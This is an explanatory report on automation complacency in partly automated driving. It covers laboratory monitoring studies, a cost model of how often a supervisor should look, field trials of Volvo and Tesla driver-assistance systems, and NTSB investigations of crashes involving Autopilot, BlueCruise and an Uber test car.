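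In December 1972, the crew of an Eastern Airlines jet near Miami were dealing with a landing-gear light and did not notice the aircraft descending until it was too late. Gawron cites the crash as an example of task distraction, while the psychologist Chris Wickens, in *Black Swans, Complacency and Automation Bias*, lists it as over-reliance on the autopilot. Both descriptions are reasonable, since the crew could give the light their full attention only because they thought the autopilot was holding the altitude.

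### Why competing tasks matter

Parasuraman and colleagues found that people noticed automation failures better when monitoring was their only task than when they also had manual work. A simple vigilance account predicts the reverse, because nothing breaks the monotony of monitoring alone. The 2010 review accordingly concludes that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. People attend to the work that will visibly suffer without them, and less to the work that seems to get done without them. This fits the opportunity-cost account of vigilance, which is the account under which teaching people about a system's limits could help most.

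Eye-movement data showed that Bagheri and Jamieson's participants with the highly reliable routine looked at the gauges less, but they steered and managed fuel no better than the other participants. Perhaps those two tasks were so easy that extra looks did not help, in which case these participants gave up some ability to detect failures for very little benefit.

Shifting attention between tasks doesn't explain all the differences between people, either. Gawron describes a study by Prinzel and colleagues (2001), in which 40 students did the same three kinds of task. Those who scored high on a questionnaire about their potential for complacency were worse at monitoring and also at tracking, which they did by hand. If they had just moved their attention from monitoring to tracking, their tracking should have held up or improved. They also scored higher on proneness to boredom and on everyday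 lapses such as missing road signs, so the questionnaire may partly measure general distractibility. For such people, the problem may not be a lack of knowledge about the automation.

Changing the task can restore monitoring without teaching people anything new. In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) temporarily gave the automated task back to the participant. Some participants got it back at a fixed point, and others only if they had been monitoring poorly. Both methods improved detection of malfunctions after the automation resumed. Doing the work by hand may have reminded people what a malfunction looked like, or given them a reason to look at that part of the screen again, but the experiment does not separate these explanations.

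The experimenters gave these participants three tasks and, at least in Bagheri and Jamieson's version, told them that all three mattered equally. The driver of a Level 2 car has no official second task, only distractions such as a phone, a passenger or a train of thought. Near-perfect detection in the monitoring-only condition suggests that a driver who leaves the phone alone may do much better than the 33% figure implies. But that condition did not last for months or include the temptation to pick up something else.

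### Trust and what people do

People who teach a system's limits usually hope to correct users' trust. They expect users who learn that the system can fail to trust it less and therefore watch it more. Bailey and Scerbo (2007) found the link between trust and monitoring in a laboratory, where people who trusted a system more monitored it less effectively.

Wickens separates trust (an attitude) from dependence (what people do) and notes that the correlation between them is positive but often low. People ignore automation they trust if they enjoy doing the job themselves, and they use automation they distrust when they are overloaded or when a supervisor insists. He concludes that researchers should not use trust, which is easy to measure with a questionnaire, as a substitute for dependence.

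USAARL, the US Army's aeromedical research laboratory, found a similar gap in a study of automation use. People who were inclined to trust automation in general also trusted the specific system more, but neither kind of trust predicted whether they used it. The work itself affected use more. Participants were more likely to delegate subtasks that kept changing, such as tracking, and they followed the automation more when their mental workload was high. As with Riley's pilots, the study looked at use, not monitoring, but it still weakens the assumption that changing what people believe about a system will reliably change what they do with it.

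Apart from any effect on trust, information can help by showing people what to check. Wickens reviews 15 studies of what he calls transparency, which includes both teaching people beforehand how the automation works and could fail, and displays that show its reasoning or confidence while it is running. Transparency reduced the harm that an automation failure did to performance in 12 of the studies and increased it in none. Because transparency includes live displays, the benefit cannot all be attributed to teaching.

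### How often a supervisor ought to look

Calling someone complacent implies that they should have looked more. Moray and Inagaki (2000) objected that this blames operators for missed signals that may be "the fault of poor systems design", as quoted in *Complacency* by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance. They also argued that someone with several things to watch has to divide a limited number of looks among them, and that a source that rarely produces anything deserves few. Such a person will sometimes miss a failure even while dividing attention perfectly well, so a missed failure does not prove complacency.

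This objection undermines many of the early conclusions, which relied mainly on detection rates. Researchers can still study complacency by working out how often people ought to look and comparing that with their eye movements. Moray later called people who look too little complacent, those who look too much sceptical, and those who look about the right amount "eutectic".

Bagheri and Jamieson built such a standard for the three-task simulation. They assumed that a person makes at most one glance per second and can look at one display at a time. If x, y and z are the glances per second that go to the gauges, the steering display and the fuel display, then:

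x + y + z ≤ 1

Each display has a cost that depends on how often the person looks at it. The cost is 1 for someone who never looks and so fails the task completely, and 0 for someone who looks constantly and does it perfectly. To find the curve between these points, the researchers had people look at one display in time with a metronome and measured how badly they did at different rates. The best strategy is the set of glances that minimises the total:

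C = C₁(x) + C₂(y) + C₃(z)

For the highly reliable routine, the answer was about 23% of glances at the gauges (one every 4.3 seconds), 65% at the steering (one every 1.5 seconds) and 12% at the fuel (one every 8.5 seconds). The answer was almost identical for the unreliable routine, because a failure lasted ten seconds and could come at any time. Catching a given share of failures therefore took the same rate of looking whether there were two or seven.

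By this standard, people with the highly reliable routine looked at the gauges too little, while those whose routine varied came close to the best rate. All the groups also tended to look at the steering too little and the fuel too much, so people with reliable automation were not the only ones who scanned imperfectly.

The under-watching seemed to grow over the first 30 minutes and then ease, and after about 80 minutes this group was checking the gauges roughly as efficiently as the others. Bagheri and Jamieson take this as evidence against complacency, which ought to grow with exposure to a reliable system. Their evidence is thin, since each group had only about six people and the overall improvement over time was not statistically significant. The group's detection rate stayed low even after its monitoring improved. With only two failures in each ten-minute block, that could be noise,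 or the participants could have been looking at the gauges again without paying attention to them.

Much of the argument also depends on the standard's use of the percentage of failures missed, which treats missing one failure out of two as equal to missing three and a half out of seven. Someone who counts the number of failures missed, or the damage they do, would look at a reliable routine less often. The model also has no direct penalty for looking and finding nothing. At the recommended rate, a person looks at the gauges about 140 times in ten minutes, which is 20 looks per failure with the unreliable routine and 70 with the reliable one. If finding a failure is what rewards people for looking, as Jerison and Wing argued in 1963, the person with the more reliable system gets far less reward for the same effort.

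### When accurate knowledge recommends less watching

Moray and Inagaki's point becomes clearer with money attached. Suppose that looking away has some value to a supervisor, who could use the time to rest or think about something else. Watching is worth the losses it prevents. If watching catches every failure, then:

value of an hour's watching = failures per hour × chance of harm if missed × size of the loss

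In a hypothetical example, a system fails once every 500 hours, and a missed failure has a 10% chance of causing harm that costs the supervisor $100,000. Watching is worth 1/500 × 0.1 × $100,000 = $20 an hour. If engineers make the system ten times as reliable, watching is worth $2 an hour. A supervisor who values an hour of free attention at $10 should watch the original system but not the improved one.

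The supervisor in this example stops watching because they know the system's exact failure rate. Accurately teaching people how rarely a system fails could therefore lead those who had overestimated the danger to watch it less. Wiener made a similar point in 1981, when he wrote that experience, training and knowledge contribute to complacency, although they are supposed to prevent accidents.

Everyday use also leads people to watch a reliable system less, because it keeps contradicting the warning that the system can fail. If a system fails once every 5,000 hours, a person who uses it for 300 hours a year would wait about 17 years on average to see a failure. Wickens calls such failures black swans and notes that the typical user never sees one. He argues that people learn more robustly from experience than from description, so he recommends letting them experience a failure in training.

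The $100,000 in this calculation covers only the supervisor's own loss, but a car that hits someone also harms that person, their family and perhaps a passenger. If those losses come to another $900,000, watching is worth $200 an hour with the first system and $20 with the improved one, and the supervisor should watch both. The failures also add up across users. If a million people each use the improved system for an hour a day and none of them watches, it fails 200 times a day and causes harm about 20 times, although each user's own risk is small. This is a good reason for the rules to require constant watching even when an individual's own calculation does not support it.

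Innes-Jones, whose work Aerossurance discusses, proposes asking whether a person saw the risk and whether they were willing to accept it, instead of calling them complacent. Information about a system's limits mainly helps people see the risk, which suggests that a lesson would have to do more than state the failure rate. A driver who fully understands the risk but ignores the risk to other people needs a different argument, or a penalty.

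Knowing the conditions in which a system is likely to fail changes the value of watching it in another way. Suppose that 90% of failures happen in a recognisable tenth of the hours, such as those on sharp curves or among roadworks. An hour of watching is then worth far more in those conditions than at other times, as the table shows. All the figures are invented.

| What the supervisor counts and knows | One failure per 500 hours | One failure per 5,000 hours |
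|---|---|---|
| Own loss, average failure rate only | $20 an hour | $2 an hour |
| Own loss and other people's | $200 an hour | $20 an hour |
| Own loss, in the risky tenth of hours | $180 an hour | $18 an hour |
| Own loss, in the remaining hours | $2.20 an hour | $0.22 an hour |

A supervisor who knows only the system's average failure rate stops watching once the system improves, but one who knows which conditions are risky still has good reason, even a selfish one, to watch during them. This is probably the strongest argument for teaching specific limits instead of repeating that the system is fallible. But the same knowledge gives the supervisor a reason to look away for the other nine-tenths of the time, when a tenth of the failures still occur.

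## Where drivers' attention goes over weeks of use

Owners of partly automated cars see the system steer correctly for far longer than any laboratory session lasts. If a system's reliability leads people to look away, the change should appear during the first weeks of ownership. Several research groups have tested this by lending people such cars and filming them at the wheel. Most found that drivers did more things unrelated to driving once they were used to the system, but the size of the change depends on who the drivers were and what the researchers compared them with.

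### A month with a borrowed car

In a 2021 study by IIHS and MIT's AgeLab, *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, Reagan, Teoh and colleagues lent 20 volunteers a Range Rover Evoque or a Volvo S90 for four weeks. The Evoque had adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and keeps a distance from the car ahead. The Volvo also had Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system that adds steering. The researchers counted drivers as disengaged when they took their hands off the wheel, used a phone or handled the car's electronics.

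At first, drivers were about equally disengaged with and without automation. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* reports that after a month with Pilot Assist, drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start. Part of the increase came from drivers taking their hands off the wheel, which is weaker evidence of inattention because they could still have been watching the road.

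Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024), in *Rinse and repeat*, compared three groups of Volvo drivers, 29 people in all. Group A was the Volvo group from the first trial, so the two papers are not independent. Each participant had about 90 minutes of training and then used the car as their own for four weeks. The researchers used video of about 139 hours of driving on motorways and similar roads to measure how much of that time drivers spent on visual-manual tasks, such as using a phone or the car's screen, eating, grooming and reaching for things.

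| Group | By hand, weeks 1–2 | By hand, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | Hours of Pilot Assist, first and second fortnight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 16.8% | 5.7% | 18.8% | 1.6 and 1.0 |
| B (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 9.6% | 7.4% | 24.7% | 2.4 and 0.6 |
| C (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 18.7% | 31.8% | 33.7% | 18.0 and 7.9 |

Groups A and B were cautious at first and did fewer other things with Pilot Assist on than when driving by hand. The share of Pilot Assist time they spent on other tasks more than tripled in the second fortnight. Group A handled their phones more, while group B ate and groomed more and used electronics less. Counting only phone use would therefore have missed the change in group B.

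The increase in groups A and B is based on very little driving, though. Group B's ten drivers spent about eleven minutes on other tasks while using Pilot Assist in the first fortnight and about nine minutes in the second, when they used the system for only about 36 minutes between them. The share rose because the group used the system much less, which can happen even if the drivers who keep using it don't change their habits. If ten drivers each use a system for an hour and one of them spends half that hour eating, the group's share is 5%. If five of the other drivers then stop using the system, the share becomes 10%. Reagan and colleagues think that cautious drivers giving up on the system probably did exaggerate the difference. In their statistical model, the overall increase was significant for group B but not for group A.

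Group C's result is more reliable because it comes from about 26 hours of Pilot Assist use. From the beginning, these drivers spent roughly a third of their time with Pilot Assist on other tasks, about twice the share during manual driving.

The training for groups A and B also stressed where the automation was designed to work and what its limitations were, while group C's stressed its benefits. In the first fortnight, groups A and B spent 6–7% of their Pilot Assist time on other tasks, against 32% for group C. In the second fortnight, groups A and B together spent about 21%, which closed about half of the first-fortnight gap. One would expect this if a lesson about limits kept drivers more attentive at first and then began to wear off.

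Other explanations fit as well. Between groups B and C, Volvo updated the software and the researchers changed how they recruited drivers. Group C also drove more than twice as much as either of the others. Reagan and colleagues list the training among the possible causes and say they cannot separate them. In the journal version, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (2025), Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues suggest that group C's extensive driving on roads where the system works well may explain why its drivers were distracted so early.

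### Drivers who stayed attentive

Cooper, Crabtree and colleagues (2023) reached a more reassuring conclusion in *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation*. Their study was part of a larger project described in AAA Foundation's *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers' Experiences and Behavior Under Partial Vehicle*. Thirty people aged 18 to 55 learned to use one of five Level 2 cars, then drove it to work for six to eight weeks while cameras recorded them. The researchers advised them to use the automation on interstate highways whenever they thought it safe, and the drivers used it more than 70% of the time there.

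Once a week, Cooper and colleagues told participants not to use the automation, so they could compare the same driver on the same commute with and without it. This matters because drivers choose when to switch a system on. They tend to do so on easy roads, where they might also be more willing to text when driving by hand. Comparing automated with manual driving can therefore confuse the effect of the system with the effect of the road. Listening to the radio was the only secondary activity they saw increase with automation.

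Reagan and colleagues had no such control days, so easier roads may account for some of the difference they found between Pilot Assist and manual driving. Easier roads do not readily explain why the same groups did more besides driving while using Pilot Assist in the second two weeks than in the first, unless the drivers had become choosier about where they used it.

The reassuring result is limited because a study of 30 people can miss a moderate increase in texting, and drivers asked to use the system wherever it seems safe may form different habits from owners who decide for themselves. Cooper and colleagues also found that the cars issued more warnings as the weeks went by, which they interpret as drivers using the system in a more relaxed way.

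The disagreement is partly about what counts as attentive. Cooper and colleagues treated warnings, and whether drivers kept using automation in poor conditions, as signs of how far drivers remain "functionally vigilant", citing Fridman and colleagues (2019) for the idea. A driver who takes over on a difficult road and relaxes on an easy one does fairly well by that standard but breaks the rules of Level 2, which require constant watching.

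Other field research mostly suggests that drivers pay less attention when using partial automation. Reagan and colleagues cite work by Gaspar and Carney (2019), Ebel and colleagues (2022) and Morando and colleagues (2021), who between them found that these drivers spent more time looking down or inside the car and kept less control of the wheel. Morando and colleagues, who studied drivers using Tesla's Autopilot, saw much more hands-free driving than researchers saw in the Volvo trials.

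### Sleepiness

Cooper and colleagues also coded the videos for visible signs of fatigue and counted fidgeting, which earlier research links to mind wandering. Neither increased significantly with automation, compared with the days when participants drove by hand.

Several simulator studies that they cite found the opposite, with automation leaving drivers more fatigued because they were bored and understimulated. Cooper and colleagues think simulators may exaggerate the problem because participants cannot do the things that keep people awake in their own cars. In some simulator experiments, a second task protected drivers against fatigue, but in others, a complex second task made them slower to take over. Some of the eating and phone use in the Volvo videos may therefore have been drivers keeping themselves awake, even though it meant not watching the road. If so, telling drivers to do nothing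 else while supervising is harder to defend on a long, dull drive.

Drivers in the commuting study tended to use automation when the road demanded little of them and they were already at risk of fatigue. A researcher could easily blame the automation for fatigue that the road had caused. The control days guard against that mistake, but the result is about commuting, and long drives at night may be different. Video also records only visible signs of fatigue.

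### Familiarity and knowledge

Over weeks of use, drivers can learn where a system struggles, but they also drive hundreds of miles in which nothing goes wrong. An in-car camera records only the combined effect of both experiences on their attention.

Dunn and colleagues (2021), whom Cooper and colleagues discuss, suggest that drivers go through phases. In a learning phase, they find out what the system can do and do not yet trust it enough to take up unusual activities. In an integration phase, when they know the system better, they become more willing to turn their attention to other things. Groups A and B roughly followed this pattern, but group C seems to have skipped the learning phase. Cooper and colleagues point out that nobody had demonstrated the sequence in a single study.

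To settle the matter, a study would have to test what drivers knew about a system's limits and then film the same drivers for weeks. None of these field studies did both and compared the results. Reagan and colleagues surveyed their participants at the start and end of the trial, but asked about their attitudes to technology. The commuting project also included surveys, but Cooper and colleagues analysed the video separately. The best-informed drivers in these trials may therefore have looked away the least or the most.

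The closest thing to such a study measured mental workload. Reagan and colleagues describe research by the Utah group in which people drove the same routes just after being introduced to the car and again after using it for six weeks. At first, supervising the automation took about as much mental effort as driving by hand. After six weeks it took more effort than driving by hand, but on the simpler of two interstates it took less effort than it had on the first drive. These drivers seem to have learned where they could relax rather than becoming careless everywhere, but we cannot tell from the workload figures whether they would have caught a failure on the simpler road.

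### What driver monitoring can detect

Driver monitoring tries to influence attention without relying on what the driver knows or believes. Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) point out in *Finding windows of opportunity* that no car on the market can tell what a driver is thinking. Cars can only measure behaviour that usually goes with attention.

Steering-wheel sensors measure turning force or touch. A force sensor registers a hand only if it moves the wheel slightly, so it can miss a resting hand. Mueller and colleagues saw this in videos of people using Autopilot, which relied on a force sensor at the time. In 52% of the episodes that ended at the first and mildest stage of reminder, the driver already had at least one hand on the wheel. A wheel sensor can also fail to detect inattention, because a driver can hold the wheel while reading a phone.

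A camera that follows the head or eyes measures something closer to attention, but it does not show whether the driver has taken in what is in view. Gaze is also hard to read from video. Darkness, sunglasses and similar problems kept Mueller and colleagues' trained annotators from coding glances in about a third of the mildest episodes and in 42 of the 72 episodes in which the reminder escalated. Their figures on where drivers looked are therefore least complete for the most serious lapses.

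A car's reminders probably change only the behaviour that the car measures. Before group C's trial, Volvo made its "hands on the wheel" warning more insistent, with escalating colours and repeating tones. Group C's drivers rarely took both hands off the wheel with Pilot Assist on, and then for about four seconds on average, compared with eleven seconds for group A in its second fortnight. They still spent a third of their Pilot Assist time on other tasks. The comparison is loose, since group B hardly ever let go of the wheel even with the older warning, but it suggests that getting drivers to hold the wheel is not enough to make them watch the road.

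### What escalating reminders changed

Mueller and colleagues followed 14 people, 12 of them men, who had never used partial automation. Each drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month after half an hour of instruction in the parked car and an hour on the road. When Autopilot's force sensor did not detect the driver's hands, the car first showed a silent message with a flashing light. If the driver did not respond, the car added tones, and finally it slowed down and disabled automated steering for the rest of the trip, which is called a lockout.

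Over 12,161 miles with Autopilot on, the drivers received 3,858 reminders, about one every three miles, and 98% of these ended at the silent stage. The researchers estimate that silent reminders rose 26%, from 262 per 1,000 miles in the first week to 331 in the fourth. Reminders that escalated further fell from 4.2 per 1,000 miles to 1.5. The researchers conclude that drivers learned how the sequence worked and switched to shorter, more frequent periods of inattention.

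That is an improvement if long lapses are much more dangerous than short ones, which is likely, because the car travels further with nobody watching. The reminders do not seem to have reduced inattention overall. Multiplying their estimated number by their average length gives about 16 minutes of active reminders per 1,000 miles in the first week and about 17 in the fourth. During silent reminders and the ten seconds or so before and after them, drivers had their hands off the wheel for 33 percentage points more of the time in week four than in week one. They also spent 9 points more of the time looking away from both the road and the car's display, and 9 points more on activities unrelated to driving. Mueller and colleagues studied only these short windows, so they could not say how inattentive drivers were over whole trips.

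Drivers took about 2.8 seconds to put their hands back on the wheel in both the first and the fourth week. By the fourth week, they let go again about a second sooner once the reminder ended.

The silent reminder also drew drivers' eyes away from the road, because the car showed it on the central display. Drivers looked at the road 77% of the time before the reminder, 56% during it and 74% afterwards. Drivers may also look away when a system gives up control. Gershon, Mehler and Reimer (2023), in *Driver response and recovery following automation initiated disengagement in real-world hands-free driving*, say that after the automation disengaged, drivers apparently searched for information about what it was doing, and that the system's design probably shapes this behaviour.

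The strongest measure, the lockout, seemed to work, but most of the evidence comes from one driver, who had 12 of the 16 lockouts. Three other drivers had the rest. Lockouts fell from nine in the first week to one in the fourth. Mueller and colleagues conclude that lockouts deter serious misuse, but they had no comparison group without lockouts, so some of the fall may reflect drivers getting used to the car. Three of the four drivers tried to switch the system back on after a lockout, and the researchers note that many owners misunderstand what a lockout is.

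These drivers accurately learned how much inattention the system would tolerate and for how long, and they used that knowledge of its limits to fit other activities into the time it allowed. According to an earlier survey that Mueller and colleagues cite, regular users also tend to believe that doing other things is safer with the system on than when driving by hand. A driver who believes this treats a reminder as an interruption to manage, and knowing more about the reminders makes that easier.

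### The BlueCruise crashes

Investigators found the same weakness in a system that watches the driver's eyes. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary* (2026) covers two crashes in early 2024 in which drivers were using BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system for hands-free driving. In San Antonio, Texas, a Ford Mustang Mach-E going about 75 mph at night struck a car stopped in the centre lane of an interstate, killing that car's driver. Eight days later in Philadelphia, another Mach-E going 72 mph through a 45 mph work zone hit a stationary car and pushed it into a second one, killing the drivers of both cars. Neither the Fords nor their drivers braked or steered away before impact.

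In both cases, a vehicle ahead of the Ford had just swerved around the stationary traffic. This is the situation in the earlier example, where a driver has read that the car may not brake for a stopped vehicle revealed by a lane change. NTSB found that both drivers had adequate opportunity to see and avoid the hazard. It also found that the conditions were probably beyond what the Fords' collision-avoidance systems could handle, so preventing a crash depended on the driver watching the road.

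The San Antonio driver was distracted, probably by the navigation system, and repeatedly looked away from the road with only brief looks back. Ford's monitoring system restarted its distraction timer after each brief look at the road, so it treated a run of long looks away as separate and acceptable. NTSB concluded that his short looks at the road were not enough for him to detect the stopped car, and that monitoring systems should assess the pattern of glances over a longer period. NTSB also ruled out his experience with the vehicle as a factor in the crash.

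The Philadelphia driver was impaired by alcohol, cannabis may have made the impairment worse, and she was probably using her phone. The monitoring system could not tell whether a driver was looking at the road or at an object held in the same line of sight, so she could have been distracted by her phone without getting an alert. Given her impairment and speed, it is unclear whether an alert would have been enough.

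Driver monitoring has also been an issue in other manufacturers' cars. NTSB's *Partial Automation Investigations* lists six crashes, and in five of them, including three involving Autopilot, investigators examined how the car monitored the driver. After the BlueCruise crashes, NTSB recommended that NHTSA require every new passenger car with partial automation to have monitoring that can minimise disengagement, complacency and misuse. It asked Ford to correct both weaknesses in its new vehicles and to alert drivers through more than one sense, early enough to keep glances away from the road short. It also repeated an earlier recommendation that all new vehicles have equipment that can detect an alcohol-impaired driver and prevent or limit driving.

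## Crashes and trials involving people who knew the limits

The field trials filmed drivers without testing what they knew. Crash investigators can sometimes establish both what a driver knew and what the driver did, because they read the driver's text messages alongside the car's records. The best-documented case is Walter Huang's. He died in 2018 after his car made a mistake he had already seen it make in the same place.

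### A driver who had corrected the same fault before

Huang, a 38-year-old software engineer at Apple, commuted in a Tesla Model X along US Highway 101. In Mountain View, California, an exit lane splits off to the left, and a widening triangle of pavement between it and the through lanes ends at a concrete barrier. On 23 March 2018, Autopilot steered the car into the triangle, and the car hit the end of the barrier at about 71 mph. The official account is the NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020).

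There is good evidence that Huang knew Autopilot's limits. The owner's manual had more than 50 warnings about Autopilot. Before first using Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that steers, drivers had to accept a notice telling them to pay attention and avoid roads with faded lane markings. Huang's wife remembered someone telling him to keep his hands on the wheel, and said he watched videos about Autopilot in his spare time. Four days before he died, he texted a friend that Autopilot "almost led me to hit the median again this morning". According to KQED, the family's lawyer told investigators that Huang had also described the fault to his wife and brother.

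The car's records support this. The NTSB examined 15 days of data from his morning commute only and found two similar incidents, on 27 February and 19 March. Each time, Autosteer turned left and Huang, with his hands on the wheel, steered back within two seconds. The data did not include location, so investigators inferred the place from his routine, and they accepted that there may have been other incidents.

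The family also said that Huang had complained to his dealer about the barrier. Tesla disputed this, and a spokesperson said in Mountain View Voice's *Tesla confirms autopilot was engaged during fatal crash* (2018) that a search of its service records had found nothing to support it. Whether or not he complained to the dealer, his text message and the car's data show that he knew about the fault.

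The evidence about his attention comes mainly from his phone. A strategy game was in the foreground when the car crashed. In the preceding eleven and a half minutes, the phone had used data at about the rate of an online game. Investigators could not tell whether he was holding the phone. His wife said he never played while driving, but the phone's logs showed the game was active during his commute every day that week.

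Autosteer began turning left 5.9 seconds before impact, when the car was about 560 feet from the barrier. Two seconds later, the car no longer detected a vehicle ahead and began to speed up towards the 75 mph that Huang had set. It gave no collision warning, because Tesla had not designed the system to detect that kind of object. Huang did not brake or steer. He had about three times as long to react as he had needed on the two earlier mornings, so slow reactions are an unlikely explanation and he probably wasn't looking.

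The NTSB ruled out fatigue and Huang's familiarity with the car and the road as factors. It gave the probable cause as Autopilot steering out of the lane because of its limitations, together with Huang's lack of response, which it attributed to overreliance and to distraction, probably by the game. Huang's lapse was therefore a choice to do something else. The NTSB also found that the car's ineffective monitoring had contributed. Autopilot could allow three minutes without hands on the wheel when following another car, and it issued no reminder in the last 15 minutes of the drive.

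At the hearing, NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt wondered why the knowledge had not helped. ABC7 News' *Driver in 2018 fatal Mountain View Tesla crash was playing video game* (2020) quotes him saying that a driver who knew this, even one playing a game, should perhaps be "more vigilant at this particular location".

Knowing about the fault may have failed to protect Huang partly because the fault was intermittent. Two incidents in 15 days of records suggest that the car passed the barrier without trouble on most mornings. Both incidents ended harmlessly within a couple of seconds, which taught him that he could deal with the fault, whereas a warning is meant to make a driver more careful. A person absorbed in a game may also not notice that the dangerous place is coming up, and so not think of the fault in time.

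The phone logs suggest that the near miss on 19 March did not change his general habits. The game was active during that morning's commute and each of the next four. But the logs don't show what he did at the interchange, and he may have looked up there every day until the day of the crash.

The family's lawyer said Huang had used Autopilot in a foreseeable way, given how Tesla promoted it. That is consistent with Huang knowing about the fault, because a driver can know that a car misbehaves in one spot and still think it drives well in general. Beene and Levin (2020), in *Tesla autopilot coupled with cell phone distraction caused fatal crash, says NTSB*, quote the board's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, describing complacency about a system that "almost kind of always works, except when it doesn't".

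### An expert who took over too late

Raffi Krikorian had much broader knowledge of how such systems fail. He had run Uber's self-driving division for two years, and his team had taught drivers when and how to intervene if a car made a mistake. His essay in *The Atlantic*, *My Self-Driving Car Crash* (Krikorian, 2026), describes how his Tesla hit a wall the previous autumn with Full Self-Driving on. He was taking his children along residential streets in the San Francisco Bay Area, a drive they had done hundreds of times. The crash gave him a concussion, but the children were unhurt.

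According to his essay, Krikorian had his hands on the wheel. As the car made a turn, he felt the wheel jerk one way and then the other, and the car slowed unexpectedly. He turned the wheel to take over, but the car still hit the wall. By this account, he noticed the failure and acted, but too late. Summaries of the essay can give the impression that he had stopped paying attention. One published abstract presents the crash as an illustration of complacency reducing a driver's vigilance.

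The evidence is weaker than in Huang's case. Krikorian says his memory is hazy and some of his account comes from one of his sons, who was in the back seat. The essay cites no official finding on the cause. Krikorian says he does not know enough to conclude that Tesla's technology crashed the car. His account also cannot show what would have happened if he had left the wheel alone.

Krikorian says that the system had lulled him, but he means that he had got used to "monitoring instead of steering". A driver in that state may be watching the road and still not be ready to control the car. Krikorian cites research in which drivers needed five to eight seconds to re-engage mentally after automation handed back control, but he had a fraction of a second. Knowing more about the system's weaknesses would not have given him more time, unless it had led him to drive that stretch himself.

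Krikorian's expertise had at first led him to use Full Self-Driving by default only on highways, where lane markings are clear and traffic is predictable. Then he tried it on a local road, and it worked well enough that he made a habit of using it there. By the time of the crash, the car had driven in that mode for three years without an accident. If he had kept to his original rule, the system would have been off that day.

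Krikorian's knowledge seems to have limited where he used the system at first, but a run of successful drives then undid that effect. This is probably the most useful part of the case for anyone designing a lesson. He did not need to forget the limits for it to happen. The drivers in the Volvo trials whose training stressed the system's limits also started cautiously and became less so, in their case within weeks.

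### People whose job was to watch

A test operator's job is to supervise the automated system, while an ordinary driver may think of supervision as optional. On 18 March 2018, five days before Huang's crash, an Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian who was crossing a road outside a crosswalk in Tempe, Arizona. The car was using an automated driving system that Uber was still developing, with an operator in the driver's seat.

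According to NTSB's summary of the Tempe crash in its Mountain View report, the operator had been streaming a television show on her phone for the whole trip. NTSB identified distraction as the main factor and the lack of adequate measures against operators' complacency as a contributing one. Krikorian says that the car's sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, and that the operator looked up and took the wheel less than a second before it. He also says that there were no injuries in the pilot programmes during his two years in charge, which places the Tempe death outside that period.

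The operator's job gave her every reason to know that the test car might fail, since a reliable car would not need an operator. NTSB's summary does not indicate whether she also knew specifically that the system might fail to respond properly to a person crossing there. It does show that she chose to do something else although her job was to watch the road.

Google had seen similar behaviour several years earlier, without a crash. In 2012, it let employees from outside its self-driving team use its prototype cars for the motorway part of their commute. According to its 2015 progress report on the project, it told these volunteers that the technology was at an early stage, that they had to pay attention all the time and that they might need to take over at any moment. They signed forms promising to do so and knew that cameras were filming them.

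Within weeks, some of the people supervising Google's self-driving cars stopped paying attention. While his car was travelling at 65 mph, one turned round to search the back seat for his laptop so that he could charge his phone. Google concluded that people come to trust the technology quickly once they see it work, and decided to aim for cars that would not need a supervisor.

The volunteers had accurate general knowledge of the system, had signed a promise and had a camera pointed at them, so the trial is strong evidence against the idea that a clear briefing is enough to keep drivers attentive. The man searching the back seat had plainly chosen to do something else. The trial also has an advantage over crash cases, because Google picked the participants before anything had gone wrong. But the account of the trial gives examples without rates, and there was no unbriefed group for comparison,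 so we can't tell whether the briefing made drivers pay more attention.

### A driver who may not have known

On 7 May 2016, a 40-year-old man was killed near Williston, Florida, when a lorry turned left across the path of his Tesla Model S, which had Autopilot on. The car went under the trailer at 74 mph. The manual had told owners to keep their hands on the wheel and to use Autosteer only on highways with entry and exit ramps. The road where he crashed had ordinary junctions, so the crash looks at first like another case of a driver ignoring what he knew.

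NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) concludes that the Williston driver "either did not know of or did not heed" the manual's guidance, and that the way he used Autopilot indicated a lack of understanding of its limitations. On that finding, the crash supports the view that drivers misunderstand these systems, and teaching might have helped him.

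Even a driver who had read the manual might have missed the reason for its advice about road types. Following the advice protected drivers because Tesla had not designed the car to recognise a vehicle crossing its path, and a road with ramps has no crossing traffic. But a reader could easily take the advice as a formality. A warning that the car might not recognise a lorry turning across its path would have been harder to dismiss.

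The evidence of inattention is strong. Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip, and the car detected the driver's hands on the wheel seven times, for a total of 25 seconds. It also displayed seven visual reminders. He seems to have touched the wheel only about as often as he got a reminder, much like the drivers in the later field study who learned the timing of Autopilot's reminders. He made no input in the 1 minute 51 seconds before the crash, although he could have had up to 10.4 seconds to see the lorry and respond.

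The NTSB could not determine why he was inattentive. It found no evidence of fatigue, alcohol or other drugs, and his phone records showed no calls or texts near the time of the crash. Examinations of the phone and one of his laptops were inconclusive because both were damaged. He may have been doing something else, letting his mind wander or looking at the road without noticing the lorry, so the crash cannot be attributed to one kind of failure.

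NTSB cited "overreliance" in the probable cause of both the Williston and Mountain View crashes, although the Williston driver apparently misunderstood the system, while the Mountain View driver had described its fault to a friend. The official cause of a crash is therefore a poor guide to what the driver knew. NTSB also found inattention and overreliance in the two other Autopilot crashes it reviews in its Mountain View report, at Culver City, California, and Delray Beach, Florida, but its summaries do not establish whether those drivers knew of the weakness involved.

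### Crashes that knowledge prevented

Huang's case shows that knowing a system's limits does not always prevent a crash. It does not show that the knowledge is useless or even weak, because investigators never hear about a driver who avoids a crash by remembering that the car veers at a certain exit, holding the wheel there and steering back.

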